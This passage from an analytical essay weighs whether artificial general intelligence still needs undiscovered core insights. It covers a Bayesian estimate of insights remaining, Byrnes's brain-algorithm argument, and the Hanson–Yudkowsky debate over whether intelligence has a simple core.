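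The best reply is that training might find missing ingredients without anyone stating them. The model described earlier, which continued the list of house prices, had picked up a learning method its makers hadn't given it. It's unclear how much training can find this way, because ordinary training changes only the numbers inside a fixed design, while evolution could also change the design and the training rule.

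### Whether past finds make further ones less likely

Both commenters in the original exchange expected few big insights to remain. A long list of past discoveries doesn't by itself support that view, because it could mean either that most of the insights have been found or that many more remain.

The right conclusion depends on what they knew about the stream beforehand. If they knew it held exactly ten nuggets, finding eight leaves two, and each further find reduces the remainder by one. The total might instead be random and follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events, with a known average of ten. If people then find each nugget with probability 0.8, they should expect two to remain however many they have found, whether none or fifteen.

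With intelligence, nobody knows the average either. A standard way to represent this is to give the unknown average a gamma distribution with shape $a$ and rate $b$, which has a mean of $a/b$. Let $d$ again be the detection probability, the same for every insight, and let $k$ be the number found so far. These finds change the shape to $a+k$ and the rate to $b+d$. Since a fraction $1-d$ of insights escapes the search, the expected number still undiscovered is

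$$\frac{(1-d)(a+k)}{b+d}.$$

For example, if $a=1$ and $b=0.1$, the starting estimate is ten big insights. This estimate is very uncertain, with about a 10% chance that the true average is below one and a 14% chance that it is above twenty.

| Detection probability $d$ | Expected remainder after no finds | Expected remainder after eight finds | Chance that at least one remains after eight finds |
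|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 7.5 | over 99% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8% |

If $d$ is 0.8, each additional insight found raises the expected number remaining by about 0.2, because it suggests that the subject is rich in insights. The search as a whole still lowers that number, from ten before anyone looked to two after eight insights are found. But anyone who believes that people have found many big insights and that almost none are left must also believe that the search was nearly exhaustive.

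The number of discoveries alone can't show how thorough the search was. We would expect eight discoveries if a subject had eight insights and the search found them all, but also if it had eighty and the search found a tenth of them. The count is also uncertain. With $d$ at 0.8, a strict count of four gives an expected 1.1 insights still to be found, and a generous count of twelve gives 2.9. The model also assumes that insights are independent, but real ones aren't. Without backpropagation, for example, attention would have been of little practical use.

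Even if two big insights remain to be found, AGI may be possible without them. Similarly, airlines flew passengers across the Atlantic in propeller planes for years before the first passenger jet entered service in 1952. In *What comes after AGI?* (2026), Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, lists technological paradigm shifts as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling, better coordination between AI agents, and AI that improves itself. So someone can think known methods will reach AGI and still expect important discoveries afterwards.

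Whether the known insights are enough matters most for predicting when AGI will arrive. Even if they are enough, a big insight that hasn't been found yet could still cause a jump, because a laboratory that buys vast amounts of hardware to scale up current methods will have that hardware ready if someone finds a much more efficient method.

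## The case that a simple core of intelligence is still undiscovered

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and brain algorithms, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) that the human brain runs a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has worked out and that large language models (LLMs) lack. If he is right, decades of failed searching show only that this core is hard to find.

### The brain as a working example

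Byrnes starts by observing that people can found companies and grow them to a billion dollars a year in revenue without guidance from a more intelligent species. LLMs in 2025 couldn't do this, because they needed people to set their tasks and keep them on course. Byrnes argues that since people can do it, some algorithm can too.

Byrnes locates the algorithm in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks these units all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and picks up vision, language and planning from experience. Even if they don't, his argument can be applied to the whole brain, because its design has to fit in the fairly small genome. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, so humans can't have needed many new parts. Humans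 then used the same brain to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah. Byrnes infers that the algorithm is compact and very general.

Nobody can reproduce what the neocortex does. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of contradictory theories about what its six layers do. Byrnes points out that a programmer could turn a correct and complete theory into a simulation that sees, talks and runs companies, but existing simulations are toys. He concludes that at least one important insight about learning is missing.

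The brain is proof that an algorithm for general intelligence exists, but not that the algorithm is short or much different from the ones AI researchers already use. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that the cortex runs one general algorithm, a 60% chance that the algorithm is simple if so, and a 50% chance that current AI lacks it if both are true. They should then give Byrnes's conclusion only a 24% chance.

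### How uniform the cortex is

The best evidence for a single learning algorithm comes from cases where part of the cortex gets unusual input. Neuroscientists at MIT rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, much as visual cortex does, and the animals could use it to see. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, which they process partly in areas that handle vision in sighted people.

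Still, the cortex varies from region to region. Beren Millidge (2022), in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning*, describes the brain as 10 to 15 semi-independent models, each specialised for a sense or a function. A thin layer of built-in machinery around them prepares their inputs and sets their goals. Byrnes can accept most of this, because one learning rule can train very different specialised models. An image network and a speech network may differ in size and wiring, but both can learn by backpropagation.

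A learning rule also needs a loss function, which measures the error it should reduce. LLMs start with a single simple one, next-token prediction. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, told Patel that evolution may have put much of the brain's complexity into "many different loss functions for different areas" that switch on at different stages of development. If so, someone could discover the cortex's learning rule and still have a poor learner until they also worked out the long sequence of loss functions that goes with it.

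A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* who had modelled the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help select actions) thought the cortex does roughly what a transformer does. The reader thought LLMs lack an equivalent of the areas beneath the cortex, so AGI would probably be an LLM with some extra parts. Byrnes thinks AI researchers already know about the useful mechanisms in those areas, such as learning from reward. That seems right for the general mechanisms but not for Marblestone's curriculum, which nobody has written down. But an AI might not need all of it, since some of it evolved to teach animals about food, mates and predators.

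### What the genome limits

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most about 750 megabytes. Millidge estimates that the cortex has 16 trillion connections between neurons. Even if the entire genome were used to describe them, it would have only about one bit for every 2,700 connections. The genome therefore can't specify an adult's knowledge connection by connection, and most of that knowledge must come from learning.

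But 750 megabytes is also enough for about 375,000 pages of plain text, far more than a simple insight would need. The part that specifies the brain is much smaller, because a large part of the genome has no known function and much of the rest builds and runs the other organs. One commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* put the brain's share at about one megabyte, or 500 pages. By comparison, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern LLMs. So the genome could hold an algorithm much more complicated than the ones behind today's AI. Another commenter imagined that the brain might depend on 20 separate innovations, each hard to find, which would easily fit in the genome.

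A small genome doesn't make the algorithm easy to find either. Biologists can already read the whole genome, but it describes how to grow a brain, and nobody can work out from it what the grown brain computes. As the 200-bit program example showed, even a much shorter description is far too long to find by guessing.

### Chimpanzees and culture

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split six or seven million years ago, and human brains are now about three times as large as chimpanzee brains. Millidge explains that in most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons that need disproportionately more supporting cells, so each increase in volume adds fewer neurons. Primates can add neurons without this penalty. The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, which suggests that it is mostly a scaled-up version of earlier primate brains.

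This supports Byrnes's claim that humans didn't need many new parts. It also supports the view that AI will reach AGI by scaling up, since evolution seems to have made its last big step that way. If the design is much older than humans, monkeys and apes had most of it for tens of millions of years without inventing farming. The core algorithm would then be necessary for human achievements but far from sufficient.

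Culture may account for much of the difference. People with brains like ours have existed for about 300,000 years, and for some 96% of that time nobody farmed. Individuals can do badly without the right knowledge passed down to them. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills starved in a part of Australia where the Yandruwandha people lived, partly because the two men didn't know how to prepare the local food safely. On this view, much of what looks like the power of one brain is knowledge that millions of people built up over generations, much of which is already in LLMs' training data.

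Byrnes would reply that brains produced the culture in the first place. His example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created after new schools brought them together in the late 1970s and the 1980s, though nobody had taught them a grammatical language. An LLM trained without any grammatical text would not start to write it.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines sealing a country's worth of human geniuses in a virtual world for the equivalent of 100 years. He expects the humans would emerge with new sciences and schools of philosophy, but that a large group of LLMs with fixed weights would not. Nobody has run this experiment, so it mainly clarifies the disagreement.

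The importance of culture weakens Byrnes's forecast of a sudden jump more than it weakens his claim that the algorithm exists. An AI with the brain's algorithm could read the world's libraries and wouldn't have to repeat 300,000 years of history. But it would have to experiment to learn what the libraries don't contain, and some experiments take a long time no matter how clever the experimenter is.

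### Whether LLMs already use the brain's tricks

Even if the cortex runs a simple, general algorithm, AI researchers may have found most of it. According to a commenter under *Foom & Doom 1*, Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, has written that AI models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

His 2022 estimate gives one reason to think so. He took the two areas most closely tied to language to be about 6% of the cortex and credited them with 400 to 700 billion connections. Google's language model PaLM had 540 billion adjustable numbers. If one connection does about as much work as one number, brains and LLMs get similar results from networks of similar size. (6% of 16 trillion is actually closer to a trillion, but Millidge only hoped to be right to within a factor of ten or perhaps a hundred.)

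Other researchers have found similarities in how brains and transformers are built. *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits* (2025) examines whether loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, resemble the attention mechanism in transformers. *The neuroscience of transformers* (2026) maps the transformer onto brain circuits in detail. An Oxford-led team built a model in which the layers of the cortex do self-supervised learning, where a system learns by predicting parts of its own input. These comparisons show that the brain could work somewhat like a transformer, but a transformer that resembles known brain circuits may still lack whatever matters most for intelligence.

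The learning rule is an obvious place to look for something better than current AI, because the brain probably can't use ordinary backpropagation. In 1949 Donald Hebb suggested the first learning rule that real neurons could follow, and researchers have proposed many more since. According to the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, none beats backpropagation and most do worse. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as suggesting that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us". But if nobody has found the brain's real rule, the failure of the proposed ones is only weak evidence against it.

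Some neuroscientists think they have found the simple core of intelligence. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) says a good theory of how the neocortex learns must run on known brain circuits and approximate a general learning algorithm that we already know can scale to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the missing insight can't be the cortex's basic learning rule. EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* describes another theory, published in *Nature Communications*, in which networks in the cortex learn speech, music and movement from signals available at each neuron.

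Neither theory has yet produced a program with a person's abilities, so both fail Byrnes's test. But the test is very demanding, because even a correct theory of the learning rule might fail it until someone ran it at the scale of a brain, with suitable goals and years of experience.

Both sides acknowledge that LLMs need far more data than people do, a gap that puzzled Amodei. Millidge thinks people probably learn more from each example, partly because they can seek out the experiences they need. Brains also evolved with little data to learn from, while AI developers were mostly short of compute and had less reason to economise on data. Millidge expected AGI to need more data-efficient methods but saw no "fundamental blockers". Byrnes would call such a method a new paradigm, so part of their disagreement is about how large the missing piece is.

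Byrnes also thinks LLMs can't keep learning the way people do. After training, an LLM's internal numbers normally stay fixed, and it can only take in new material as text. He contrasts this with a program that learns to play Atari games by trial and error, changing its own numbers over a million steps. A transformer could learn to copy the program's moves as a beginner or as an expert. But with its numbers fixed, it couldn't copy the learning that turns the beginner into the expert, at least over so many steps. Solomonoff induction could, because it considers every possible program, including the one doing the learning.

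Developers could let an LLM's weights change, however. A reader of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* pointed to a method that Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small update to the LLM. Byrnes didn't count this as real continual learning, by which he means acquiring new ways of thinking that build on one another for years. He left open whether some other addition to LLMs could achieve it. If one could, the missing piece might be a modest extension of current methods.

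### One graphics card and 30 years of work

Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of the new kind would need about one consumer graphics card, both to train and to run. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that LLMs needed in 2022. GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$ calculations, and a thousandth of that is $2\times10^{22}$. Ten data-centre chips, each doing $10^{15}$ calculations a second, would finish in just over three weeks. A single consumer card might need many months.

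These figures depend on which brain activities Byrnes counts as useful computation. Greenblatt roughly estimates a human lifetime at $3\times10^{23}$ calculations, 15 times as many. He estimated that this much compute cost around $200,000 in 2025 and expected the cost to fall to $30,000 within five years. Researchers outside the largest companies have therefore only recently been able to afford many experiments on this scale, so the effective search for the algorithm may have barely begun.

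Byrnes's boldest estimate is that it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, an AI much better than people at working out almost anything. In *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario, AI systems do millions of person-years of research to make the same transition. Byrnes thinks the transition would take at most about two years and might need only a single training run.

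His reason is that LLMs get a head start by imitating people, while a brain-like AI would have to work most things out for itself. Anything that could stop it from reaching superintelligence would probably also have stopped it from doing impressive work. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player was hard, but getting it far beyond that took little more than extra training. Researchers who got stuck could also look for tricks in some 100,000 papers about the brain.

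Greenblatt disagreed in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He said the short core of LLMs still took many years to develop, and that people would build a weak version of the new method before a good one. The weak version might need a thousand times as much compute as a brain and run on huge clusters, perhaps combined with LLMs. It would then do much of the work of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He estimated that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. He gave a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group had built powerful AI.

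Another commenter added that evolution keeps a change only if it helps immediately, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. In reply, someone compared this to copying a modern steam engine, which engineers developed from cruder engines that all worked. A person who copies it piece by piece may still have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

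Byrnes is probably right that a new method could look useless for a long time because LLMs have set the standard so high. A brain mechanism that helped a lizard catch flies, for example, would not impress anyone who already has an LLM. But he gives no strong reason why so little work should remain once the method passes that standard. If the brain needs 20 innovations, the first ten might be enough to get noticed, and the other ten could still take decades.

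### Yudkowsky's case for a few insights

Yudkowsky made a similar argument from evolution long before Byrnes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he pointed out that natural selection got from the ancestors we share with chimpanzees to humans in a few million years, with no sign that each improvement was much harder than the last. Natural selection can't plan ahead, so if it found general intelligence by adjusting an ape's brain, it probably didn't have to invent thousands of separate, difficult parts.

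The argument from evolution has a selection problem. We could only be asking the question on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, so its success here doesn't show that the task was easy. Crows and octopuses became fairly clever on separate branches of the evolutionary tree, which partly answers this objection. However, neither has developed science, so the last step to human intelligence might still have been unlikely.

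In 2017 Yudkowsky found further support in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. After a few days of playing against itself, the program surpassed the best human players, who had centuries of Go knowledge to draw on. It used one fairly simple design and no human games. This suggested that one good method could replace a great deal of accumulated expertise. But Go is unusually easy to learn this way, because a computer can simulate it perfectly, the winner is always clear, and losing does almost no harm, whereas a program can't practise a task like founding a company millions of times a day.

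Byrnes and Yudkowsky differ on what would make progress sudden. Yudkowsky thinks human brains and institutions are so inefficient that AI will be far better at AI research, and he has put much emphasis on AI improving itself. Byrnes thinks the decisive step comes earlier, because an AI good enough to do such research would already have the general ability that matters. In his view, self-improvement would only speed up the end of a process that was already fast.

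### Researchers who think ideas are missing

Several prominent researchers agree that current methods lack something, but most want smaller changes than Byrnes does. In late 2025 Hassabis said AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that the field was returning to an "age of research" after several years of scaling. The main problem he pointed to was that models generalise much worse than people do.

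Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, would keep deep learning but not LLMs. He wants systems that learn to predict how the world changes without predicting every detail. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, wants to combine deep learning with an automatic search for short programs. Carmack, the games programmer, guessed in interviews in 2022 and 2023 that only a handful of ideas were missing, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope.

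Most of them have money at stake. Sutskever, LeCun, Chollet and Carmack have all founded companies that pursue alternatives or additions to the standard approach, and they can raise money more easily if investors think the largest laboratories are missing something. Hassabis's company has invested heavily in LLMs, so his doubts about them are a little more persuasive. Byrnes's incentive is the opposite of a founder's, because he thinks the missing algorithm would be extremely dangerous and hopes nobody finds it soon.

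Even if a key idea is still missing, it may be found soon. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander uses the rule of thumb that something has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. The transformer has led the field for nine years, which suggests a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Laboratories also have enough hardware to scale up a new method quickly. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that the new paradigm was 5 to 25 years away, but stressed that nobody knows.

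### Whether LLMs can run ambitious projects

Byrnes predicted in 2025 that LLMs would never carry out projects such as building a billion-dollar company by themselves, even with better training and tools. *A Bear Case*, a forecast from early 2025, predicted that progress would continue but that no known way of improving AI would be enough for AGI.

As of December 2026, no LLM seems to have built such a company without human help. Byrnes predicted this, but it is weak evidence for his view, because many people who expect LLMs to manage it eventually didn't expect it by now either. A prediction that something will never happen can't be confirmed by any particular date, though one clear success would refute it.

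In summer 2026, Byrnes repeated in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that people can work things out over long periods in a way that LLMs can't, "not now and not ever". He admitted finding it tricky to turn this into concrete predictions. He was confident that LLMs would never invent technology centuries beyond our own and colonise the galaxy, but nobody will be able to check that soon.

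Byrnes illustrates his view of LLMs with made-up numbers. Suppose a random network has a $10^{-100}$ chance of completing some task. Imitating human text might raise the chance to 0.1%, and training on automatically checked answers might raise it to 90%. Imitation would then account for about 322 doublings of the chance, and the later training for about ten. A developer would care far more about the last ten, because they turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. Byrnes accepts this, but thinks the later training mostly makes LLMs better at using ideas they got from people.

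AI's results in mathematics challenge this case. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used as an example of how long people can fail to find something. Before that proof, he had argued that mathematicians could understand LLMs' new results using concepts they already had. He was looking for something more like the 200 years in which mathematicians built up modern number theory. Claude's 3SUM algorithm fits his description of LLMs' results, since it built on techniques from the early 1980s.

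Few human researchers would pass that test alone, so the business test is fairer. People may still disagree about its result, though. Byrnes counts systems with tools, images and extra training as LLMs, but a future model might also update its own weights as it works. If such a model built a billion-dollar company by itself, Byrnes could say that continual learning was the new paradigm, and his critics could say that the model was still an LLM.

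## The case that intelligence has no simple core

Byrnes thinks researchers have failed to find the core of intelligence because it is hard to find, while Robin Hanson thinks there isn't one. In Hanson's view, a capable mind is mostly a large stock of specific tools and knowledge, and people make it better by adding tools and improving the existing ones.

### Minds and cities

Hanson likes to compare a mind to a city. In a 2010 post that he and Yudkowsky included in their debate volume, he imagined some very clever people who discover a deep mathematical theory of cities and use it to design one so good that everyone moves there. He said nobody expects this to happen, because "what makes cities work well is mostly getting lots of details right". He thought the same was true of minds, and that their parts depend on one another so intricately that nobody knows enough to redesign a whole mind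 at once.

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011, Hanson said that "intelligence" was a word like "betterness". New York may be better than another city, but nobody can point to the part of it that contains the betterness. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. But he didn't think the design rested on a single idea. He guessed, based on what cognitive scientists did and didn't yet understand, that AI needed about ten more major insights.

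The city comparison exaggerates the advantage of whatever already exists. New York is valuable partly because many people live there, so a better-designed city in the desert would start with almost nothing to offer. A better learning program doesn't have this problem, since anyone with the hardware can copy it and give it the same data as the old one.

Both men admired Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that worked with rules of thumb, including rules for changing its own rules. For example, it went from "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". After a while it ran out of useful changes. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and went on to build Cyc, a huge store of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Hanson agreed with the diagnosis. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered as much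 as Lenat thought.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew almost nothing. He suggested replacing every English word in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program would play just as well, but Cyc's facts about Paris would mean nothing, because only the people reading them had understood the words. By 2011 Hanson admitted that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might need more facts or different ones. LLMs later learned a lot of common sense from ordinary text, so Lenat was probably right that programs lacked knowledge but wrong about how to supply it.

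### Subjects that resist a general theory

Hanson argues in *Irreducible Detail* that some of our best theories give us reason not to expect better ones, so past discoveries of powerful theories don't show that we will find one for intelligence. If a cheap method could predict a particular share's price, traders would use it until it stopped making money. A good code looks random to anyone without the key, so codebreakers have to learn many specific things about specific codes. Ecologists can explain in general why species fit their surroundings, but they can't work out most of an ecosystem's details without knowing many others. Hanson thinks intelligence is similar. Brains and software, he says, get smart by containing many useful parts, none of them fully general.

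The addition is weaker than the rest of the list. Finance theory explains why nobody should expect an easy way to beat the market, but no comparable theory gives a reason to doubt that a mind could have a short recipe. The ecosystem example can also support the other side, because natural selection produced all that unpredictable detail and takes only a few sentences to describe.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a more hopeful lesson from history in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Fire was once a mystery too, but it burned in similar ways in many places, which hinted at a regular process that people could come to understand. This is a good reason to think people can understand intelligence, but it isn't evidence about how long the explanation will be.

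### Small gains and wide scope

Hanson also argues from innovation in general. He says that the best locomotives improved mostly in small steps from about 1800 onwards, and that economists find the same pattern in most technologies. He spent nine years as an AI researcher, and older colleagues told him that new designs were nearly always rearrangements of old ones.

In *How Different AGI Software* (2016), Hanson argues that progress towards AGI should be smoother than progress in a single product. One clever idea can transform a firm's washing machine, but a nation's economy grows steadily because it combines the work of many firms. If an economy has 10,000 equally important tasks, an innovation that doubles performance on one of them raises the average by 0.01%, and one that doubles performance on a hundred raises it by only 1%. AGI has to do nearly all of the tasks, so Hanson expects it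 to improve steadily, as a nation's economy does.

This arithmetic works only if each innovation affects few tasks. A better learning method that every task relies on would improve all 10,000 at once. Hanson recognises this, and says that anyone who expects one small team to leap ahead must believe that AI advances in bigger, more general steps than other software. He asked them to show this with a formal dataset of software projects and innovations. If the gains from some group of AI programs were unusually broad and large, the data would also give a rough probability that one team could capture most of the value.

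Nobody seems to have built this dataset. A reader of the post offered a small piece of it from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The program that beat the best human players had gained about 400 points in a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Two changes to the program added about 80 points each, which together made up roughly 40% of the gain. A few others added 25 to 35 points each, and many added less. But a program that plays one game can't show how widely AI innovations apply.

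### What citations can show

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson proposed an easier test. If a few big ideas drive machine learning, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations. He pointed to an article in *Science* reporting that citations are distributed among papers in the same way in most disciplines, after adjusting for each discipline's average citation rate. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that this is true even of mathematics.

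In 2008, the physicists Filippo Radicchi, Santo Fortunato and Claudio Castellano found that this curve is roughly lognormal, meaning the logarithm of a paper's citations follows a bell curve with a variance of about 1.3. On such a curve, the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of all citations, the top 10% about 44%, and the bottom half about 13%. Hanson describes this as not very lumpy because the most-cited papers get a fairly small part of the total, which is a fair description of the top 1% but not of the top 10%.

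These figures cover whole disciplines, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for machine learning alone. Even if machine learning's citations followed the usual curve, that would prove little. Hanson grants that mathematics has a few very powerful core results, yet its citations follow the same curve as those of other fields. So the curve probably can't reveal whether intelligence has a simple core. Hanson also allowed that fields might differ in some deeper way that citations don't show.

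The curve also fits badly among the largest ideas, where the fit matters most. If a million papers followed it exactly, the most cited would have about 120 times the average number of citations. In 2025 *Nature* ranked a Microsoft paper as the most cited of this century, with well over 100,000 citations. The paper introduced a form of the shortcuts that help very deep networks learn. Even if the average paper had a hundred citations, this one would have over a thousand times as many. A 1951 paper on measuring protein has more than 300,000, so such outliers aren't unique to machine learning. Researchers cite both papers mainly because they use the methods, so a huge count doesn't necessarily indicate a deep principle.

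### Minsky's society of agents

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, gave an earlier version of the view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He asked what magical trick makes people intelligent and answered, "The trick is that there is no trick." He described a mind as a society of small processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder switches on others that start the tower, add to it and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks relies on others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place.

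Minsky explained learning in a similar way. If someone pours water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one, young children usually say there is now more water. Minsky supposed that one agent judges by height and another by width, and that the child follows the one that judges by height. In his account, an older child has also acquired a manager, which notices when the two disagree and passes the question to an agent that remembers that nobody added any water. The child has become smarter by reorganising existing agents. Minsky differs from Hanson, who thinks the arrangement of a mind's parts matters much less than having more and better parts.

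The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby went further in an essay for Edge, proposing an "iron law of intelligence" under which a program that makes you clever about one thing makes you stupid about others. He therefore thought that there could be no master algorithm, and that brains become more intelligent by adding more kinds of specialised program. Something like this law holds across all conceivable worlds, because whatever helps a learner in one world would mislead it in another. But a mind only has to work in our world, where many tasks share regularities. AlphaZero, for example, learned to play both chess and Go well with one method.

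Minsky's book shows how many simple parts might add up to a mind, but it doesn't rule out that a simple process could assemble them.

### Uneven machines

The uneven abilities of current models give this view new support. Claude found a 3SUM algorithm that researchers had failed to find for decades, but no LLM seems to have built a large company by itself. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, advises firms not to choose a system by a single benchmark score. He wants providers to report results for each category of task, so that firms can give most weight to the work they do.

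Models tend to be strongest in areas such as mathematics and programming, where developers can score enormous numbers of practice attempts. This unevenness counts against a single general ability, because with one, skill in research mathematics should carry over to ordinary office work. Developers also build practice environments for particular pieces of software. On this version of the view, a model is good at what it has practised and a few similar things, and "general intelligence" means having practised nearly everything.

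However, a general learner with uneven practice would look the same. A lawyer is better at law than at plumbing, but that doesn't show that the two skills need different kinds of learning. A more informative test would measure how much practice in one field improves performance in another. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which looks like evidence for a general ability. Yudkowsky made a similar argument to Hanson in 2011, pointing out that people who score well on one mental test usually score well on the rest. Hanson replied that abilities can rise together because they draw on a shared resource, even if they share no mechanism. For LLMs, the obvious shared resource is compute.

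### Fields that evolution never prepared people for

People do well in subjects that were no use to their ancestors, such as quantum physics and contract law. Evolution had no opportunity to build a separate module for each of these subjects. *Secret sauce for intelligence* quotes an argument that the subjects must therefore share deeper problems, and that humans have some general way of solving them.

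A defender of Hanson's view compared the brain to a toolbox. Someone with a saw, a drill and a screwdriver can build a wardrobe and many other things, even though no single tool is a wardrobe-builder. A mind could be general in the same way if its tools covered enough of the small steps that tasks have in common. That explains why people can do new things, but it makes the tools sound quite general. If tools that evolved for foraging also work for quantum physics, each of them must capture something that very different problems share.

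Hanson gives much of the credit to culture. He thinks our ancestors became slightly better at watching others, copying them, controlling their hands and making distinct sounds, and that together these changes crossed a threshold after which knowledge could build up from one generation to the next. In *What Makes Us Smart* (2023), Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna similarly criticise "Great Brain" theories, which credit inventions to the brainpower of individuals. Physics students spend years absorbing what other people worked out. But Hanson's list of changes is short. If a handful of general abilities let humans acquire all the rest, that is closer to Yudkowsky's ten insights than to the thousands of details that make a city work.

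### One method for many fields

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero's success without training on human games counted against Hanson's expectation that each field would need many components from many companies. The program was even simpler than the original AlphaGo, with one network instead of two.

Hanson replied that computer scientists have long had simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and he doubted that one more tool would ever make those combinations unnecessary. He said the way to find out was to look at how complex the most capable broad systems are. This is a good reply for Go alone, and a commenter in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also treats game-playing AI as an exception.

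LLMs are much harder for him to explain. A few years after Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard transformer with a lot of compute was beating all sorts of specialised programs, without extra training for each task. GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2, but with 175 billion adjustable numbers instead of 1.5 billion. The same method produced a system that could translate, answer questions and write simple programs.

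### A simple learner full of complex content

In the discussion of AlphaGo Zero, a reader who leaned towards Hanson said he would be pushed the other way if AI systems kept getting more capable without getting more complex. Whether this has happened depends on whether the system includes its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The 30-page guide that Greenblatt thought could convey the core of modern LLMs would take up about 60 kilobytes. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly six million times as much. GPT-3 used nearly the same learning method as GPT-2 but had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

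In 2011 Hanson said that machines were far behind people and would somehow have to get what is in our heads. Yudkowsky said that an AI with the right design could absorb it from the internet. LLMs got much of it by training on text from the web, so each man can claim to have been right.

In the same debate, Yudkowsky pointed out that Hanson had to show both that minds need a lot of content and that there is "no master trick to learning or producing content". Next-token prediction is such a trick for learning what people have already written down. Hanson was right that a capable mind contains a lot of content, but wrong to infer that people would have to supply it piece by piece.

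The trick for producing new content is less complete. AlphaGo Zero generated its own knowledge of Go, but only because a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Knowledge about new drugs or new companies has to come from trials in each field, many of them slow and expensive. Hanson's view is strongest for this kind of knowledge.

It remains unclear whether the short learning method deserves to be called a simple core of intelligence. A core is supposed to account for most of general intelligence, but a learner and its data work together like the length and width of a field, so it makes little sense to ask which one accounts for most of the result. GPT-3's design would produce nonsense without the words it was trained on, and even a trillion words are only stored text without a good learner.

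For forecasting, it matters more whether the learner or the data is scarce. Google published the transformer in 2017 and much of the web is open to anyone, so neither gave a single team a lasting lead. But if one team privately found a learner that needed a thousandth of the data, it could gain the kind of advantage Yudkowsky expected, even if the resulting mind was as full of detail as Hanson's New York.

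## How long simple ideas go unnoticed

Nobody has found a simple core of intelligence, but that is strong evidence against one only if people usually find short, valuable ideas quickly. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely depend on a breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. But he lists a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He adds Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect, which he says ended decades of confusion.

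An example helps Byrnes only if the idea was short and valuable and plenty of people were looking for it.

### Suitcases, bats and Bitcoin

Bernard Sadow, who worked for a luggage company, applied for a patent on a suitcase with wheels in 1970, the year after people first walked on the Moon. The idea was very simple, and it later took over the market. But few people were looking for it. Other inventors had already put wheels on luggage without much success, and shops turned Sadow down at first. His experience shows that sellers can misjudge what customers want, which is different from researchers missing something they are looking for.

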